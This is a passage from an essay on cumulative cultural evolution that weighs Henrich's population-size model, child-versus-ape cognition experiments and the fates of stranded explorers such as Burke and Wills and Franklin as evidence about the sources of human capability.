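The critical population is about 83 when *a*/*b* is 5, about 616 when it is 7, and about 1,670 when it is 8. Each increase of 1 in this ratio, which measures a skill's difficulty, multiplies the required population by about 2.7. If a population fell from 4,000 to 1,000, people would gradually lose a skill with a ratio of 8 but keep improving one with a ratio of 7, though more slowly than before. Henrich's model can therefore explain why a society might lose complicated skills while getting better at simpler ones.

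*N* is the number of people whose skills a learner can draw on, which may be much larger or smaller than the local group. *The origins of human cumulative culture* estimates that a male chimpanzee may see about 20 other adult males use tools in his life, while a hunter-gatherer may see more than 300. By the equation for *N*, a pool of 20 could maintain skills with a ratio of up to about 3.6, and a pool of 300 up to about 6.3. This strengthens the case for social contact as an explanation of why human culture took off, although the calculation assumes that both species copy equally well, which they may not.

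### Tasmania and the Polar Inuit

Henrich built the equation to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had no spear-throwers, fishhooks, nets or fitted winter clothing. Henrich starts from an estimated population of 4,000, leaves out children, and assumes that men and women learned different skills. This gives an *N* of about 1,000, or 800 if he also leaves out older people who were unlikely to take up new practices.

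The archaeological record suggests that some of the difference came from loss. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones had vanished from Tasmanian sites by 3,800 years ago, although one archaeologist has argued that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer.

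Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego to answer the objection that the missing tools were no use in Tasmania's climate. The Ona and Yahgan lived in a similar but colder place and also hunted seals and birds. They fished, sewed clothes and canoes, and made bone-tipped arrows in a process with 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison is good evidence that such tools were useful on a cold coast, but weaker evidence that population size explains the difference, since two places differ in many ways.

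The loss itself is also in dispute. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, accept only bone points as a certain loss. People made these by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface, which was probably easier than making the baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes that Tasmanians still made afterwards. If so, Tasmanians lost a simple skill and kept more difficult ones, the opposite of what Henrich predicts. Henrich had argued that people probably used some of the bone tools to sew warm clothing, in which case they lost that craft too. He also thought the canoes were much less sophisticated, describing them as crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim beside and pull. Because the evidence depends on disputed judgements about which crafts people had and how difficult they were, Tasmania gives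 the equation only modest support.

The Polar Inuit of north-western Greenland are a clearer case of loss, though a different kind. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich tells how an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older and most knowledgeable members. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows or fish spears, nor build the long entrance passages that kept heat in their snow houses. About 40 years later, they met Inuit from around Baffin Island and regained these skills. They very likely had a use for kayaks in the meantime, since they took them up again as soon as someone could show them how to make one.

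This episode shows that people can lose essential know-how without becoming less intelligent, and that need alone may not bring it back for decades. But the Polar Inuit lost their experts in a single disaster, whereas Henrich's equation describes gradual erosion through imperfect copying, which nobody observed there. In his 2004 paper, Henrich mentions possible parallels in the Pacific, where the Torres Islanders of Vanuatu were using flimsy bamboo craft in the early twentieth century although their ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. He admits that this evidence is too thin to favour any particular model.

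### Do larger populations have more complex tools?

A single island or epidemic cannot settle whether population size affects technology, so researchers have compared many societies. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Only two supported the prediction. One was Kline and Boyd's 2010 study of ten fishing and farming societies in Oceania, where larger populations had more complex tool kits. The other covered small-scale food producers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) also reports that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex tool kits. This result is more persuasive because Collard is one of the theory's critics.

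In four of the six studies that found no effect, environmental risk was the only factor that correlated with complex technology. The anthropologist Dwight Read had already argued that Henrich's model conflicts with evidence from hunter-gatherers. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* summarises one of his objections, that some small populations maintain highly complex technologies. Arctic peoples, for example, have small populations and elaborate equipment. This would not refute the model if such groups were in contact with many others, or if learners differed so much that the critical population was small. But researchers have rarely measured either, and without measurements almost any tool kit could be made to fit the model.

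In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to Vaesen and colleagues that the theory concerns the number of people who share information, whereas the negative studies counted people in groups that had plenty of contact with their neighbours. They also objected that several of those studies reused the same or very similar data and that one contained no test. Their point about contact is fair, and it may explain why islands give clearer results than continents. It also means that a positive result based on census figures is poor evidence for the theory unless researchers know how isolated the population was.

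Vaesen and colleagues also objected to the equation's assumption that all learners find and copy the best expert. In many small societies, people mostly learn from their parents, and simulations in which everyone learns only from a parent or follows the majority show no benefit from a larger population. Henrich had addressed part of this objection in 2004. If people copy the best person only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly, but the critical population stays the same. Henrich and colleagues add that people commonly learn first from their parents and later from someone better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, say they learned most skills from a parent, but boys and young men also learn from great elephant hunters. It therefore seems safe to assume some learning from experts, though this does not show that population size made much difference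 in any particular society.

Another objection is that people need not give up a technique when they become less skilled at it. A population that catches 90 fish a day with its nets instead of 100 may keep the nets, practise more or trade for food. Henrich and colleagues reply that some techniques fail all at once. Someone who forgets how to make a bowstring has no working bow, and knowing how to feather arrows is then useless too. Each description is surely right for some tools, so a smaller population might lose its bows but keep its nets.

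The definition of complexity also matters. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) defines it by how much the parts of a technique depend on one another, and finds a much smaller role for population. Henrich and colleagues answer that population has an effect even in this model when learners copy the best person. They also point to Adrian Bell's study of women in Tonga learning a difficult style of weaving. The learners' skills followed the Gumbel curve, and Bell's estimates of *a* and *b* made loss of the technique plausible if teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans had lost the technique after Europeans arrived, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

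### Experiments on groups

In laboratory experiments, researchers don't have to guess who was in contact with whom. In one by Derex and colleagues, which Henrich and colleagues describe, participants saw how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complex tool that earned more. They could see how well other group members did and choose whom to copy. Small groups were much more likely to lose the complex tool permanently and return to the simple one. This result is close to what Henrich's equation predicts, even though participants did not always copy the best performer.

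Having more people to copy can also hinder improvement. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which chains of participants made paper planes and could see planes by one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distances improved over the generations when participants saw one person's planes, by about as much as they did for people working alone. They did not improve when participants saw planes by two or four people, even though this gave them access to better planes. An exploratory analysis suggested that seeing several planes at once may have overloaded participants' memories, so that they copied less selectively.

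Groups can also be too closely connected, because people stop exploring alternatives if everyone copies the same leading design. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, knowledge is more likely to accumulate in larger or partially connected groups. Groups with some separation can develop different ideas and combine them later. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models such contact between populations and finds that combining their repertoires produces further innovations, some of which may then allow the population to grow.

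Historical changes in communication can help separate the effect of contact from that of population size. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, Henrich cites a rise in innovation in Britain after 1840, when anyone could post a letter for a penny, and a fall in the United States when Prohibition closed the saloons. Neither event suddenly changed the size of the population. Prohibition changed much besides conversation, and Britain was already industrialising, so neither case isolates the effect of contact. But together with the Polar Inuit's recovery, they are stronger evidence for the effect of connectedness than the tool-kit comparisons are for the effect of population size.

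### What this means for premise 2

According to the amended premise 2 of the inner-loop account, the capability surge came from people who passed on what they learned and added to it. Rogers' model supports both parts of the amendment. In the model, neither individual learners, who pass nothing on, nor copiers, who add nothing, make the population better off over the generations.

Individual ability still matters, both for discovering improvements and for recognising which ones are worth copying. A modest change in brains could therefore have allowed a population's knowledge to keep growing instead of stopping at a fixed ceiling. But the same could happen if groups that had lived apart began to meet, even if their brains did not change. Both are possible in the models, and the evidence on population size is too mixed to show which one started the human surge. The original reading is harder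 to reconcile with the Polar Inuit, whose capabilities fell within a generation and recovered after a visit, while their ability to learn presumably stayed the same.

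## Whether young children out-think apes or out-learn them

In the models, a modest difference in brains can start cumulative culture, but it is not clear from them what that difference is. Humans might reason better than other apes, or they might mainly be better at learning from one another. The two are hard to separate in adults, because an educated adult reasons with words, numbers and methods learned from other people. Psychologists have therefore compared apes with very young children, who have had less time to learn these.

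According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans differ from other apes chiefly in skills for learning from others, and their other cognitive advantages develop from these skills during childhood. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) predicted from this hypothesis that, at some age before schooling, children would do about as well as apes at reasoning about objects but much better at communicating, copying and understanding other minds. If humans just had greater general intelligence, children should be ahead by a similar margin in everything.

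Two other claims are easy to confuse with this one. Henrich argues that human populations owe their success in so many habitats to accumulated know-how, which could be true even if children reasoned better than apes from birth. The primatologist Carel van Schaik's version, which covers apes as well as humans, is that species with more opportunities for social learning also evolve to be better at individual learning. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016), which van Schaik co-wrote, found that among zoo-living orangutans, Sumatrans solved problems better than Borneans, which are more solitary in the wild. If he is right, it would not be surprising for humans to be better than apes at individual reasoning.

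### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees, aged 3 to 21, lived in African sanctuaries, and the orangutans, aged 3 to 10, lived in a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

Ten tasks concerned the physical world and included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two quantities was larger, and using a stick to reach something. The other six were social and included copying the solution to a problem, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

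| Share of responses correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| The other three causality tasks | 80% | 63% | 61% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (reading goals and gaze) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

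The overall scores match the prediction closely, but the individual social tasks fit it less well. Social learning was tested in only three trials, yet it accounts for about two-thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees, because the social average gives equal weight to social learning, communication and theory of mind. The apes did as well as the children in one social task, which was gesturing to show the experimenter where a reward was. The children's biggest advantage was in copying, the skill that matters most for cumulative culture.

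The tie on physical tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends partly on a single trial with a stick, in which the chimpanzees did far better than the children. The children did better on the other three causality tasks, such as judging from a noise where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore be special in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including the thoughts that cause people's behaviour. They suggest that this ability evolved first for understanding people and was later extended to objects.

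Guessing also makes the physical scores more alike. Subjects could guess in nine of the ten physical tasks but in only two of the six social ones. If one species knows the answer to a two-choice task 60 per cent of the time and another knows it 40 per cent of the time, lucky guesses raise their scores to 80 and 70 per cent, which halves the real difference.

### From two years old to four

Children who tie with apes at two and a half may pull ahead later. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues, 2014) compared 48 children with 49 chimpanzees and bonobos of roughly the same ages, from about two to four. At two, the children were already ahead on social tasks but not on physical ones. By three they were ahead on both, and by four the physical gap was wide. The apes' scores did not improve significantly over these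 ages. Children and apes did equally well on three further tasks that measured attention and motivation, so boredom is unlikely to explain the difference.

Wobber also followed 44 young apes for three years. As a group, they did not reliably understand a person's goal from a failed attempt until age seven, whereas children did so at two. Children could copy a demonstrated action by three, but the apes still could not at eight.

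Most of the apes were orphans, and those raised by their mothers did better on the physical tasks overall. Early hardship may therefore explain some of the physical gap, but it seems less likely to explain the social one, since orphans and mother-reared apes had similar social scores.

The cultural intelligence hypothesis can explain why children moved ahead of apes on physical tasks, since by four they had spent two more years learning from other people. But human brains also mature slowly, so an inherited advantage in reasoning might appear late. Wobber favours the cultural explanation because of the order in which skills appeared. When an experimenter teasingly pulled a toy away, some children looked up at the experimenter's face. No child passed any of seven other tasks, social or physical, without also doing this. Among the apes, physical skills more often came first. This fits the hypothesis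 but does not establish it, because children will pass an easy task before a hard one even if the first doesn't help with the second.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also copy differently from apes. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (2005), Horner and Whiten showed 12 young chimpanzees how to get food out of a box. The demonstrator first removed a bolt on top and poked a stick into the hole beneath it, which achieved nothing, then opened a door at the front and pulled out the food with the stick. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both parts. When it was transparent, they could see the stick hit a barrier under the hole, and they tended to go straight to the door. Children aged three and four copied the useless part with either box.

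The chimpanzees made better use of what they could see. They also copied actions when they could not see how something worked. Researchers once concluded that chimpanzees emulate, aiming for the same result in their own way, while children imitate the actions themselves. Tomasello (2018) accepts that later research has softened this contrast.

In 2007 Lyons, Young and Keil named children's habit of copying pointless steps overimitation. They first trained children aged three to five to spot such steps, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children still copied pointless steps with new objects, even after an adult had told them to copy only what was necessary. Lyons and colleagues argue, in the abstract quoted in *The hidden structure of over-imitation* (Bownds, 2007), that children can't help copying the steps because they have already taken the adult's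 actions to be part of how the object works.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe other explanations for overimitation, the copying of irrelevant steps. Children may think everyone ought to do the task that way, or they may copy everything at first and leave steps out later. Childish confusion cannot fully explain overimitation, since adults copy irrelevant steps more faithfully than preschool children do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that overimitation appears in different human cultures, but that experimenters have not found it in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans.

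This habit of copying every step wastes effort in a laboratory but could help knowledge accumulate. Many useful techniques are causally opaque, meaning that their users do not know why they work. Suppose a technique has ten steps and a learner can see no reason for three of them, one of which is essential. Dropping all three would save a little time but ruin the technique, while copying all ten would preserve it without the learner having to understand it. In the earlier model of a growing stock of knowledge, such copying lowers the share of techniques that a population loses each generation.

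Faithful copying preserves useless steps as well as useful ones, and it improves nothing unless someone experiments. The evidence that it matters for cumulative culture is also indirect. Humans overimitate and accumulate a great deal of culture, while other apes do neither, but humans differ from other apes in many other ways. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* mentions limited representational abilities as another possible reason why other animals accumulate so little.

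### Were the tests fair to apes?

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that none of the comparisons they examined, including the 2007 study, can show an inherited difference in social intelligence. The experimenters tested apes through bars or mesh and recruited children mainly through advertisements. The 2007 study compared toddlers with apes as old as 21. Wobber's comparison deals with the age problem but leaves most of the others.

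The objection that the testers were human is one of the easier ones to answer. Herrmann and colleagues found no evidence in earlier studies that apes did worse on these social tasks with a human than with another ape. By their own measures of temperament, the children were shyer than the apes. A cage or an unfamiliar tester should also have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tasks, but the chimpanzees did as well as the children on those.

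Unequal preparation is harder to dismiss, because it could affect social tasks alone. By two and a half, a child has spent years among people who point at things and hand them over, and has been talking for about a year. Most captive apes have had little of this experience. Leavens and colleagues cite an older experiment in which subjects had to follow a human's pointing to find hidden objects. The children did better than the apes on average, but two apes that had grown up in human surroundings, Chantek and Erika, did about as well as the children. Two animals are a small sample, but their results suggest that experience accounts for much of the difference in this skill.

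Some differences between apes and children seem to remain even when humans raise the apes. Human infants interpret other people's actions in terms of goals by about nine months, according to *What's Special about Human Imitation*. Apes develop similar skills only after two or three years, whether or not humans raised them.

The battery may also miss real differences in ability between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes. Ravens have also matched great apes on a version of it, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Perhaps all these animals are about equally capable. But if the battery is too coarse to separate a baboon from a chimpanzee, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers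 is poor evidence that the two reason equally well.

Recent work also casts doubt on giving apes a single social score. Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, tested 48 apes from four species on six tasks over a year and a half. Apes that did well on one non-social task tended to do well on others. Their scores on social tasks were unrelated to one another, so an average of them may combine several separate abilities. Rearing and previous experience of research also predicted performance, according to Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*. Bohn says in the same article that nobody has built assessment tools specifically for ape cognition. These results make the overall social gap of 38 points hard to interpret. They do less to undermine the gap in copying, which Herrmann and colleagues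 measured separately and Wobber found again with different tasks.

### Memory for sequences, and reasoning about relations

The individual-intelligence explanation would be stronger if apes lacked some general ability that copying depends on. Memory for sequences is a good candidate, because sentences and recipes both depend on order. An ape that cannot remember the order of steps will copy badly however closely it watches.

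In one experiment, bonobos had to respond one way when a screen turned blue and then yellow, and another way when the order was reversed or one colour appeared twice. They had not learned the distinction after 2,400 trials. Human adults find such tasks very easy. Some researchers conclude from results like these that humans have a genetic advantage in representing sequences.

Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that the apes did not realise that order mattered, so they designed a task in which it mattered for a physical reason. An experimenter dropped two items, each either a wad of paper or a reward, into an opaque tube. If paper went in first and a reward second, the paper stopped the reward from falling out of reach. Any other sequence left no reward within reach.

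One chimpanzee, Masindi, learned the task in 324 trials. Two others had not learned it after 300. Children aged 3 to 11 chose correctly 78 per cent of the time when the sequence physically caused the reward, but only 52 per cent when it predicted the reward without causing it. Three-year-olds got little more than half right in both cases. Children aged 4 to 10 did better with the physical connection, and 11-year-olds did about as well without it. Children evidently need either a causal clue or years of experience to understand such a task, so earlier studies probably exaggerated the apes' handicap.

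They did not invent it, though. The children had only 18 trials, including training, and Reindl and colleagues accept that a large gap remains. The task also required working memory, since subjects had to remember what was already in the tube while they watched the next item go in. The remaining gap may therefore reflect a difference in working memory rather than in memory for sequences, which would fit the individual-intelligence explanation equally well.

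There is a similar dispute over reasoning about relations, such as seeing that a pair of cups is like a pair of shoes because the items in each pair are identical. Animals find this difficult, but so do preschool children, who prefer to match the objects themselves. Reindl and colleagues describe experiments in which four-year-olds succeeded after practicing on a simpler matching task, and did better when a story gave the problem a causal setting. So an apparent lack of reasoning ability can be a habit of attending to something else. But a hint that is enough for a child might not be enough for an ape.

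### Learning power and what the learner takes in

The human inner loop, the learning that goes on inside one brain, could be more powerful than an ape's, or it could mainly receive better material. Kliesch's hypothesis, as summarised by Moore (2025) in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, relies largely on the second. Human babies are mentally alert long before they can move around. A curious young chimpanzee can go and explore, but a baby has to watch its caregivers deal with the world. These early habits of attention might persist, leaving humans inclined to learn from others and apes inclined to find things out for themselves. Adults reinforce the difference, since apes seldom if ever teach their young explicitly, according to *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*.

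Apes raised by humans offer a partial test, because they have an ape's brain and some of a child's experience. They became much better at following pointing, as Kliesch's hypothesis suggests they would. But they did not come to understand goals as early as children do, and none has gained the knowledge of an ordinary ten-year-old. Better material to learn from is therefore not enough without a brain that can use it.

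Children's advantage over apes is clearest in learning from other people, where it is already large at age two. This is a specialised difference in mental power, and it also gives the brain better input, since a child who copies well can acquire skills that an ape beside it would miss. We don't yet know whether humans also start with better general reasoning. The tie between children and apes at two and a half is too fragile to rule it out, and the children's lead at four could come from either brains or culture.

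This means that within-lifetime learning did become more powerful in the human lineage, as the original reading of premise 2 of the inner-loop account requires. But much of that added power is useful only among people who already know something worth copying.

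## Explorers who starved where local people lived well

Stranded adults can reason, plan and talk, and they badly want to find food, but they lack local knowledge. If humans live in so many habitats because individuals can work out what each one demands, such people should usually manage. Many have starved instead, sometimes within walking distance of local people who were eating well. Boyd and colleagues call these episodes "the lost European explorer experiment". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

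1. Healthy, motivated adults with modern brains became stranded.
2. Local people lived in the same place on resources that the newcomers could also reach.
3. The newcomers had time to learn how to feed themselves, but failed.
4. General intelligence is therefore not enough for humans to live by foraging. They also need know-how that other people have accumulated.

### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

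Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* opens its case for cultural learning with Robert O'Hara Burke's expedition across Australia. In 1860 Burke led three other men from Cooper Creek, in the desert, towards the north coast. They took 12 weeks of food for a journey that lasted about four months, and one of them died on the way back. Burke, William Wills and John King reached their depot on the evening of 21 April 1861, but the support party had left earlier that day.

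It had buried about 215 pounds of flour, oatmeal, rice, sugar and dried meat for them, according to Wills's journal, which Jackson printed in *The Australian Exploring Expedition of 1860*. The three men set out twice for Mount Hopeless, where they expected to find a cattle station about 150 miles away, and both times turned back for lack of water. By the middle of May both their camels were dead. They came to depend on fish from the local Yandruwandha people and on a plant called nardoo.

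Nardoo is a small fern that grows on mudflats after rain and leaves hard spore cases on the dry ground. The spore cases contain thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine (vitamin B1). A shortage of thiamine causes beriberi, which damages the nerves and weakens the legs. Aboriginal people made nardoo edible by pounding the spore cases, washing the meal with water and baking it into cakes, according to a chapter by the anthropologist Philip Clarke reprinted in the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *Published documents relating to the culture and language of Aboriginal people* (2023).

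The explorers had eaten these cakes but did not know how to make them. On 7 May the Yandruwandha gave Burke and Wills more fish and nardoo than they could finish. According to *Narrative of John King*, the two men could not explain that they wanted to be shown how to find the plant. Three days later Wills went out looking for a nardoo tree. On 17 May King noticed the spore cases on the ground, and the men thought they could now support themselves for as long as they needed.

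Burke, Wills and King gathered nardoo and pounded it with a stone from a deserted shelter. By 20 June they were eating nothing else, four to five pounds a day between them, and Wills wrote that he could not understand why it disagreed with him. He and Burke died around the end of the month. The National Museum of Australia attributes their deaths to malnutrition, which beriberi accelerated. King's lasting nerve damage and death at 33 support this diagnosis. Cold probably contributed too, because a fire had destroyed most of the men's belongings and Wills was sleeping in rags in midwinter.

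It is less certain that the explorers died because they didn't know how to prepare nardoo. The Australian Native Plants Society explains that mixing the flour with plenty of water washes away or dilutes the enzyme. But Clarke quotes an 1894 observer who described people pounding nardoo, kneading it with water and baking it in ashes, with no separate washing. Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* adds that Aboriginal preparation only partly neutralised the enzyme, and that the Yandruwandha got vitamins from a varied diet. Having little else to eat may have harmed the explorers as much as preparing nardoo badly. They lacked local knowledge either way, but if their limited diet was to blame, they needed to know how to find other foods as well as how to cook nardoo.

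### Franklin, Strain and Narváez

Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage, with 128 officers and men, two ships and three years of food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, in what is now northern Canada, in September 1846. In April 1848 the 105 men still alive set off south on foot, according to Gizmodo, and none survived. Smithsonian Magazine lists starvation, exposure, exhaustion and scurvy among the likely causes. Cut marks on some of the bones match Inuit accounts of cannibalism. *Study questions the role of lead poisoning in Franklin Expedition deaths* (2018) describes an X-ray study of the men's bones that cast serious doubt on a once popular explanation, lead poisoning from the ships' tinned food.

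The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on and around the island for almost a millennium. Boyd and colleagues describe what a hunter had to know to catch a seal in winter, and a newcomer who had worked out only half of it would have caught nothing. The hunter looked for a breathing hole under the snow and smelled it to check that a seal still used it. He felt the shape of the chamber with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. Then he covered most of the hole, hung a bit of down over the gap and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The harpoon had a detachable head on a line, which let him hold the seal until it tired. Seal fat also fuelled the lamps on which people cooked and melted ice for water, since there was no wood to burn.

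In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 Americans into the forest of Darien, in Panama, against the advice of the local Cuna people. Their only fishhook broke, and they could not make working hooks, spears, weirs or canoes as the Cuna did. They accidentally poisoned themselves by eating plants and a toad. Most lived on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six died before a British survey party arrived with Cuna guides and canoes.

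The Spanish expedition of Pánfilo de Narváez ended worse. About 300 men marched inland from the coast of Florida in 1528 and lost contact with their ships. They ate their horses, forged nails out of stirrups and spurs, and built five boats to escape along the Gulf coast. Storms, thirst, hunger, disease and fighting killed nearly all of them. Only four reached Spanish settlements in Mexico, in 1536. One was Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, who had spent years among the peoples of what is now Texas, at times as a slave and at others as a trader and healer. By his account, these peoples also went hungry for part of every year, so this case fits premise 2 less well than the other cases do.

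### Explorers whom local people fed or taught

If know-how made the difference, outsiders who got help from local people should have done better in the same places. King is the closest thing to a control, because he made the same journey and ate the same food as Burke and Wills. Henrich and McElreath write that he wandered off, delusional, and that an Aboriginal group rescued him. But in King's own account, he followed the Yandruwandha by their footprints because his nardoo was running out. When they signalled that he should leave, he pretended not to understand. He shot birds for them and treated a woman's sore arm, and they fed him until a relief party found him on 15 September.

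King's survival shows that people could live at Cooper Creek that winter, and that even a man in his condition could recover enough to survive there. It does not show that learning to cook nardoo would have saved his companions, because King lived mainly on food the Yandruwandha gave him, not on food he foraged himself. He had also been the strongest of the three before the others died.

Two other members of the expedition came closer to being taught. Late in 1860 Myles Lyons and Alexander McPherson got lost while carrying messages to Burke, and their Aboriginal guide, Dick, left them with local people while he went for help. The rescuers found McPherson gathering nardoo and Lyons baking it into cakes. According to Clarke, the two had lived on small amounts of it for weeks, though that may have been too short a time for beriberi to develop.

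The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island in the Arctic, starting in 1903. According to Boyd and colleagues, he went looking for the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds. His expedition survived and became the first to get through the Northwest Passage. John Rae, a surgeon with the Hudson's Bay Company, had used Inuit methods half a century earlier. He built snow houses, travelled with small parties and lived largely by hunting. In 1854 he brought back the first Inuit reports of how Franklin's men had died.

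These comparisons all suggest that local know-how helped explorers survive, but in every case the groups differed in other ways too. Amundsen had a crew of six to feed, while the officers who left Franklin's ships had more than 100 men. Amundsen and Rae had also planned to live partly as local people did, whereas Franklin's men tried this only after their own plan had failed, if they tried it at all.

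### How well the premises hold

The explorers were often in poor health. Burke's party could barely walk when it reached the depot. But Wills wrote on 26 April that rest and better food had cured the heaviness in his legs, and he expected to be fit for anything within a week. His final decline began a month later, when he was living largely on nardoo. Ignorance also caused some of the sickness. Inuit hunters did not suffer from scurvy as European sailors did, because they ate fresh meat and fish, which prevent it.

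Some explorers also refused help. When Yandruwandha people came to the camp one night with nets of cooked fish, Burke knocked the nets out of their hands and told King to shoot. King explained that Burke was afraid they would always be around. Cooper Creek is therefore poor evidence that Europeans could not learn from their neighbours, and Wills, who was friendlier, did learn a little. But Burke's refusal makes the expedition a better test of what intelligence can do without teachers.

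The third premise, that there was enough time, is weaker. Henrich and McElreath say the party had seven months in the desert before its supplies ran out. But for most of that time the men were marching on rations and did not need to live off the land. Burke and Wills began looking for the source of nardoo in the second week of May, less than two months before they died, and at that point they still hoped to walk out. Franklin's men had far longer, but until 1848 they also had ships and stores.

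The explorers also did not have quite the same resources as local people. At Cooper Creek, people stretched finely woven nets across the waterholes at night and kept heavy grinding slabs at their seasonal camps. The women's pounding went on far into the night, and the neighbouring Diyari had a word for this labour that meant "always pounding". Three weak men had neither the equipment nor enough people to do the same. On King William Island, the problem was the size of the party. Boyd and colleagues describe the region as unproductive even by Arctic standards, but the island as rich in animals. Both descriptions could be true if there was enough food for small groups of Netsilik who moved with the game, but 105 men travelling together might have starved even if several of them had been good hunters.

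The choice of cases is a more general problem. People remember these expeditions because they ended in disaster, and nobody has counted all the stranded parties and worked out what share survived. A few clear failures can refute the claim that intelligence is enough to survive anywhere, but they can't show how often intelligence fails or how much local knowledge improves the odds.

Some castaways did survive alone. The Scottish sailor Alexander Selkirk lived by himself on an island off Chile from 1704 to 1709. He hunted goats, first with a gun and then by chasing them on foot, and sewed their skins into clothes. But the climate was mild, earlier sailors had brought the goats, and Selkirk was a tanner's son who had landed with a hatchet, a knife and a kettle. He relied on skills he had learned in Scotland and at sea, which happened to suit the island.

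Every stranded explorer brought a cumulative culture of his own. Narváez's men could make nails because they already knew about forges. Burke's party ate portulaca, a succulent that other explorers used against scurvy, and Wills doubted that they would have got back to the depot without it. Clarke points out that the Aboriginal men whom explorers hired as guides had skills that were useful well outside their own territory. So these cases compare people whose know-how suited a place with people whose know-how mostly did not, rather than people with culture and people without it.

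### Twenty people and twenty monkeys

*Cultural Evolution*, by Henrich and his co-authors, describes a thought experiment in which the reader and 19 friends parachute into the Ituri Forest in central Africa with no equipment. A troop of 20 capuchin monkeys from Costa Rica lands there too. Henrich and his co-authors expect more of the monkeys than the people to be alive after six months, because few readers can make a net, light a fire without matches or tell which plants are poisonous.

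The monkeys are also far from home, which makes the contest fairer than one against local animals. They would probably do better than the humans, but partly because of their bodies. A capuchin can climb to its food and eat it raw, while people, as the chapter says, are poor climbers and depend on cooking. A human loss would therefore show only that intelligence could not make up for both a body that needs cooked food and a lack of local knowledge, not that it was useless. The chapter also describes a real case in a forest, away from ice and desert. Eight convicts escaped into the Tasmanian forest in 1822 with a steel axe, and over three months they fed themselves only by stealing from Aboriginal people and eating one another.

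### Where the know-how came from

Even with these weaknesses, the cases are strong evidence that people who live by foraging depend on knowledge passed down to them. Explorers who could navigate by the stars, keep scientific journals and build boats could not feed themselves for long in places where local adolescents could. No plausible difference in intelligence explains this, and the outsiders who fared best were usually those whom local people fed or taught.

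The cases are much weaker evidence about how that know-how arose. By Boyd and colleagues' dates, people took about 10,000 years, or 400 generations, to get from the latitude of Moscow to the Arctic Ocean. Each generation could start with clothes and hunting methods that nearly suited the next stretch of country. Even if intelligent individuals made most of the improvements along the way, as Pinker's account suggests, a stranded crew would still have failed because it had only two winters to make them all.

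Supporters of the cultural explanation accept part of this. Richerson and Boyd argue that individual learning, creativity and selective imitation are key to building up traditions, although they think fairly weak intelligence is enough if a whole population applies it for many generations. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) examined the roles of individual intelligence and the group in a computer-based experiment where people and simulated learners made virtual artefacts. Human reasoning was important for innovation, but groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time.

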